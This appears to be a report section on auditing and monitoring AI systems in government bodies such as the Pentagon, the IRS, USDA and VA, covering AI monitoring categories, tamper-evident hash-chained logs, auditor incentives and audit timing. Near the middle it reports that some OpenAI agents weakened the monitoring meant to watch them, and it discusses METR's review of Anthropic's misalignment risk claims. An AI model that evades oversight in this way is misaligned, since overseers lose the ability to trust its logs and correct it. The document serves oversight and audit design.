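- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or begun to.

At least three of the ten must therefore have started to create an oversight body without having identified any operational risks.

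GAO cautions that ten selected cases can't show how common these problems are. Even if it had chosen the cases at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 AI uses, and officials thought the real number was probably higher.

The seven positive answers are the offices' own statements about what they plan to do. To confirm them, an auditor would ask for the latest monitoring report and the name of the person who acts on it. The three uncertain answers are more informative, because an office that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system has probably not put anyone in charge of monitoring it.

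GAO also found that a council meant to resolve questions about responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 and had no charter setting out its duties. Officials at four of the ten components said collaboration could have helped with difficulties they had during that time. GAO and *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) both report that the division responsible for this work had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The department agreed to write a charter and address the staffing, but GAO still listed both recommendations as open in October.

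### The US tax agency

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), looked for evidence that the IRS had checked the data behind its high-impact AI. Of five cases, one had documents describing the test procedures and the other four had no testing documents, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). TIGTA's report, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* (number 2026-208-059), is dated 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

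Managers told TIGTA that they had carried out the checks but had not made it a priority to document or standardise them. That may well be true, but without a record an auditor can't tell whether a check was done carefully, and nobody can repeat it when the data change. Five cases are also a small part of the total. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

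The IRS agreed with the recommendations and told TIGTA that it had already introduced standard procedures for data quality. It said it would complete impact assessments of the high-impact systems it already uses by November 2026, seven months after the White House deadline for such safeguards.

The IRS does collect data on its chatbots' performance, but TIGTA found the data too unreliable to show whether the chatbots work, according to *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026). Unreliable data can be worse than none, because a manager who already has figures has less reason to look further.

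### Failures that recur

Several of these audits found that responsibilities were unclear. Two Dutch organisations had outsourced an algorithm without agreeing who would do what, the Pentagon's council had no charter, and CISA had no roles specific to its privacy tool. In a separate audit of the IRS, GAO found several bodies that oversaw individual AI uses but none that managed AI investments across the agency. A drift alarm is of little use in such organisations because nobody has the job of responding to it.

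Many agencies also rely on their own staff to report what they use. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) lists about 84 AI uses, based on a yearly self-report. Its inspector general warned that this "can create a false sense of security", according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. The inspector general's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommends a risk assessment and a formal authorisation decision before any AI technology runs on the department's network.

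Pressure to adopt AI quickly is one likely cause of weak oversight. MeriTalk, a government technology site, reports that USDA did not introduce the minimum safeguards for its critical AI systems by April 2026, and that the inspector general concluded it had put adoption ahead of security and governance. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the inspector general examined AI chat tools that staff use and found that leaders' emphasis on removing barriers to innovation had influenced their decisions about oversight and led to insufficient risk management, according to FedScoop. Those leaders could fairly argue that delay also does harm, but they would need monitoring to show that the tools help more than they harm.

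Agencies can be slow to fix the problems that audits find. In December 2023 GAO told VA to correct its list of AI uses, and VA had still not done so as of September 2025 (Harris, 2025, *Veterans Affairs*). The number of uses that VA reported rose from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024.

Auditors may report missing documents so often partly because they usually examine documents. The Dutch probation inspectors found the swapped formulas, probably the most harmful fault in any of these audits, by examining the calculation itself. Systems with complete documentation may have similar faults.

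### How much is known about monitoring

Operators have little evidence about which monitoring methods work. The review by Naveed and colleagues covered 94 sources, 57 of them from outside academic publishing, such as companies' own guides. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, only nine included an evaluation in live use, 24 included tests offline or under controlled conditions, and 45 had no formal evaluation.

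Naveed and colleagues divide a working system into five layers: the preparation of inputs, the model's outputs, any agent built on the model, the computers that run it, and the work that depends on the result. The review found that most monitoring concerns the model's outputs and that no source covered all five layers. If a hospital's blood results started reaching its sepsis model two hours late, monitoring the outputs might show fewer alerts, but staff would need to check the inputs to find the cause.

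Software does most of the observing and alerting in these approaches, but people still have to configure the monitors, investigate alarms and respond. An agency that buys monitoring software will get more alarms, which a team with three of its ten posts filled may not be able to handle.

NIST's March 2026 report, AI 800-4, collects practitioners' views on monitoring AI systems. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by specialists from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The report sorts this material into six categories of monitoring and describes the difficulties in each.

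| Category | Question | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Keeping logs across many separate machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Capturing how people and the AI influence each other |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Identifying deceptive behaviour |
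| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Working out which policies apply |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Defining measures of benefit |

Across all six categories, organisations share little information about data, model components and incidents, and they struggle to hire people who can do the work. Sharing incident reports would help them detect rare faults. If ten hospitals use the same model and each sees one strange failure a year, each may put it down to chance. If they pooled their reports, they would see ten similar failures and have more reason to suspect the model.

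The workshops collected specialists' opinions and examples but did not measure how often each problem causes harm. Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. They also left basic questions open, such as who should monitor a system, how often, and how much of the work to automate. Vadlamani and colleagues have since turned the six categories into six kinds of audit. They consider human factors particularly hard to audit because no good benchmarks exist, although an auditor can plant errors and check whether a team catches enough of them to meet its own pass mark.

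### Access to models, data and logs

No single kind of auditor sees everything. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, but may wait a long time for access to anything beyond the outputs. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe for the code, training data and evaluations of models similar to one used in Rotterdam. The newsroom took nearly two years to get enough material for its experiment. If an operator updates its model every three months, an auditor who waits that long will test a version about eight updates old.

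The newsroom attributes the rarity of independent audits to proprietary code, data privacy and agencies' fear that a bad result would damage their reputation. Privacy and commercial secrecy can be legitimate reasons to keep material from the public, but an auditor can often still examine the data on the operator's premises, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the results.

Access to confidential material can change an auditor's opinion. Anthropic argued in a report on its own risks that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the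 models' abilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even though METR and Anthropic agreed on the overall level of risk. An auditor who sees confidential material should say publicly what kind of material it was and whether it made the findings more or less favourable. Otherwise the public can't tell how much of the conclusion rests on evidence they can't see.

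Logs raise a further problem if the system can change them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them, which is a good reason to keep logs where the system can't alter them. One way to protect a log is to give each record a code calculated from its contents and the previous code:

hₜ = H(recordₜ, hₜ₋₁)

H is a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short code that changes unpredictably if even one character changes. The operator sends the latest code to the auditor every evening. If somebody later edits a record from March, the codes from that record's date onward no longer match the ones the auditor received. The auditor cannot detect events that the system never logged this way, so they also compare the number of records with an independent count, such as the number of requests on the supplier's bill.

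### Who pays and who chooses the question

Private auditors are usually paid by the organisations they audit. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $500,000 from a client over the next five years, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that client from 10% to 50%. Writing the report would cost the auditor an expected 0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000. Most auditors may resist the temptation to soften their findings, but the reader of a favourable report cannot tell whether its auditor did so.

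A contract that the operator can't renew removes the prospect of future fees, but each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning. A regulator could also choose the auditor and charge the operator. That breaks the link between the auditor's findings and its next contract, but the regulator has to know enough to choose well.

Who decides what an audit examines matters as much as who pays for it. The Netherlands Court of Audit chose the nine algorithms it audited, and a Senate report led GAO to audit the Pentagon. An operator that commissions an audit can limit it to checking whether a written procedure for human review exists. The auditor can then truthfully confirm that it does, even if the reviewers miss most errors. The published report should therefore state who set the scope and what the auditor asked to examine but could not.

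Internal oversight can have a similar conflict of interest. According to GAO, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer is responsible both for developing and deploying AI and for overseeing its responsible use. Since August 2025 the officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. An office under orders to speed up AI may be reluctant to delay a project, though GAO's findings don't show that this arrangement caused any of the gaps.

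### Known tests and outdated certificates

An operator that knows the test in advance can prepare for it without improving the system. Vadlamani and colleagues cite a 1990s case that the software company Pendragon brought against Sun Microsystems over the CaffeineMark benchmark. To look for this kind of tuning, an auditor can run the known test alongside new cases of the same type. If a system gets 470 of 500 known cases right and 440 of 500 new ones, the difference is 6 ± 3.5 percentage points. The new cases might be harder, so the auditor also runs both sets on a version from before the operator saw the test. If the old version does equally well on both, tuning probably explains the difference.

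Operators can also prepare their staff and paperwork for an audit. With a month's notice, they can write missing monitoring reports or bring in extra reviewers. Auditors can guard against this by checking when each file was created, waiting until they arrive to choose which weeks to examine, and making some visits without warning.

A certificate can also remain valid after the system it describes has changed. Chauvin and colleagues, who tracked commercial language models (see the section on updates), found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, the chance that a model stays the same for t years is e^(−0.86t), or 42% after one year and 8% after three. The estimate is rough, because the researchers could not confirm every change and some models change much more often than others. Still, it suggests that if a system built on a hosted model receives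 a three-year certificate, the model will usually change before the certificate expires.

A useful certificate names the exact model version, settings, instructions, population and use that the auditor tested, and lists the changes that would invalidate it. If a favourable finding depends on a system's limited abilities, as METR's did, that list should include any more capable version.

### Periodic, event-triggered and continuous audits

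| Timing | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic, such as once a year | Can cover the whole system, including changes that nobody reported | A failure may last for months before the auditor arrives |
| After an event, such as an update or an incident | Tests the system when a new fault is most likely | Misses gradual drift and reviewers who slowly stop checking |
| Continuous | Can reveal a measurable failure within days or weeks | Covers only what the system records and someone can score |

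An operator can estimate a sensible interval for periodic audits. Let c be the cost of an audit, λ the number of serious failures per year, and h the harm a failure does per year while it lasts. If audits take place every T years and always find the failure, it lasts T/2 years on average. The yearly cost of audits and harm is then

c/T + λhT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2c/(λh))

Suppose an audit costs $60,000, a serious failure occurs every two years, and each failure does $240,000 of harm a year until it is found. The best interval between audits is √(120,000/120,000), or one year. If the harm were four times as great, the best interval would be six months. If the audit missed half of the failures present, the average failure would last 18 months under yearly audits instead of six months, so it may be better to improve the audit before making it more frequent.

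Periodic audits also take time to publish. GAO's Pentagon survey closed in August 2025, and the report came out 14 months later, though GAO had updated its case summaries to March 2026. An agent's model, tools and instructions could all change several times in that period.

Event-triggered audits focus effort on what has changed. Testing the formulas when the probation service introduced them could have exposed the swap before judges relied on the scores. But somebody has to decide whether an event has occurred, and an operator that wants to avoid an audit can call an update minor, much as Dutch organisations had an incentive to call their systems low risk. The triggers should therefore be easy to verify, such as a new model version, a new group of users, a drift alarm or the loss of a quarter of the reviewers.

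Continuous auditing, which Vadlamani and colleagues favour, can catch changes between scheduled visits. At the benefits office from the previous section, an independent expert could re-read 200 randomly chosen decisions a month, which takes 20 hours at six minutes each. If 2% of decisions are normally wrong, the expert would find about four errors a month, and chance alone would trigger an alarm set at nine or more errors in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 6%, the alarm would have about an 85% chance of going off in the first full month.

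This works because the expert can establish the right answer quickly. The outcome of a loan or prison sentence may take years to emerge, so continuous measurement would mostly track inputs and outputs. Vadlamani and colleagues also acknowledge that large audits need automatic data filtering, which can introduce errors, and that using one AI model to audit another leaves open who audits the auditing model. A human auditor who works alongside the operator every day may also gradually lose independence, particularly after helping to design the controls.

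For most high-stakes systems, it makes sense to combine three approaches. The operator measures continuously and gives the auditor the raw data. Agreed events trigger short tests of whatever changed. A full audit each year covers intended use, human supervision and the monitoring itself. During the full audit, the auditor also checks the operator's reported events against version numbers, user permissions and invoices, because an unreported event doesn't trigger a test.
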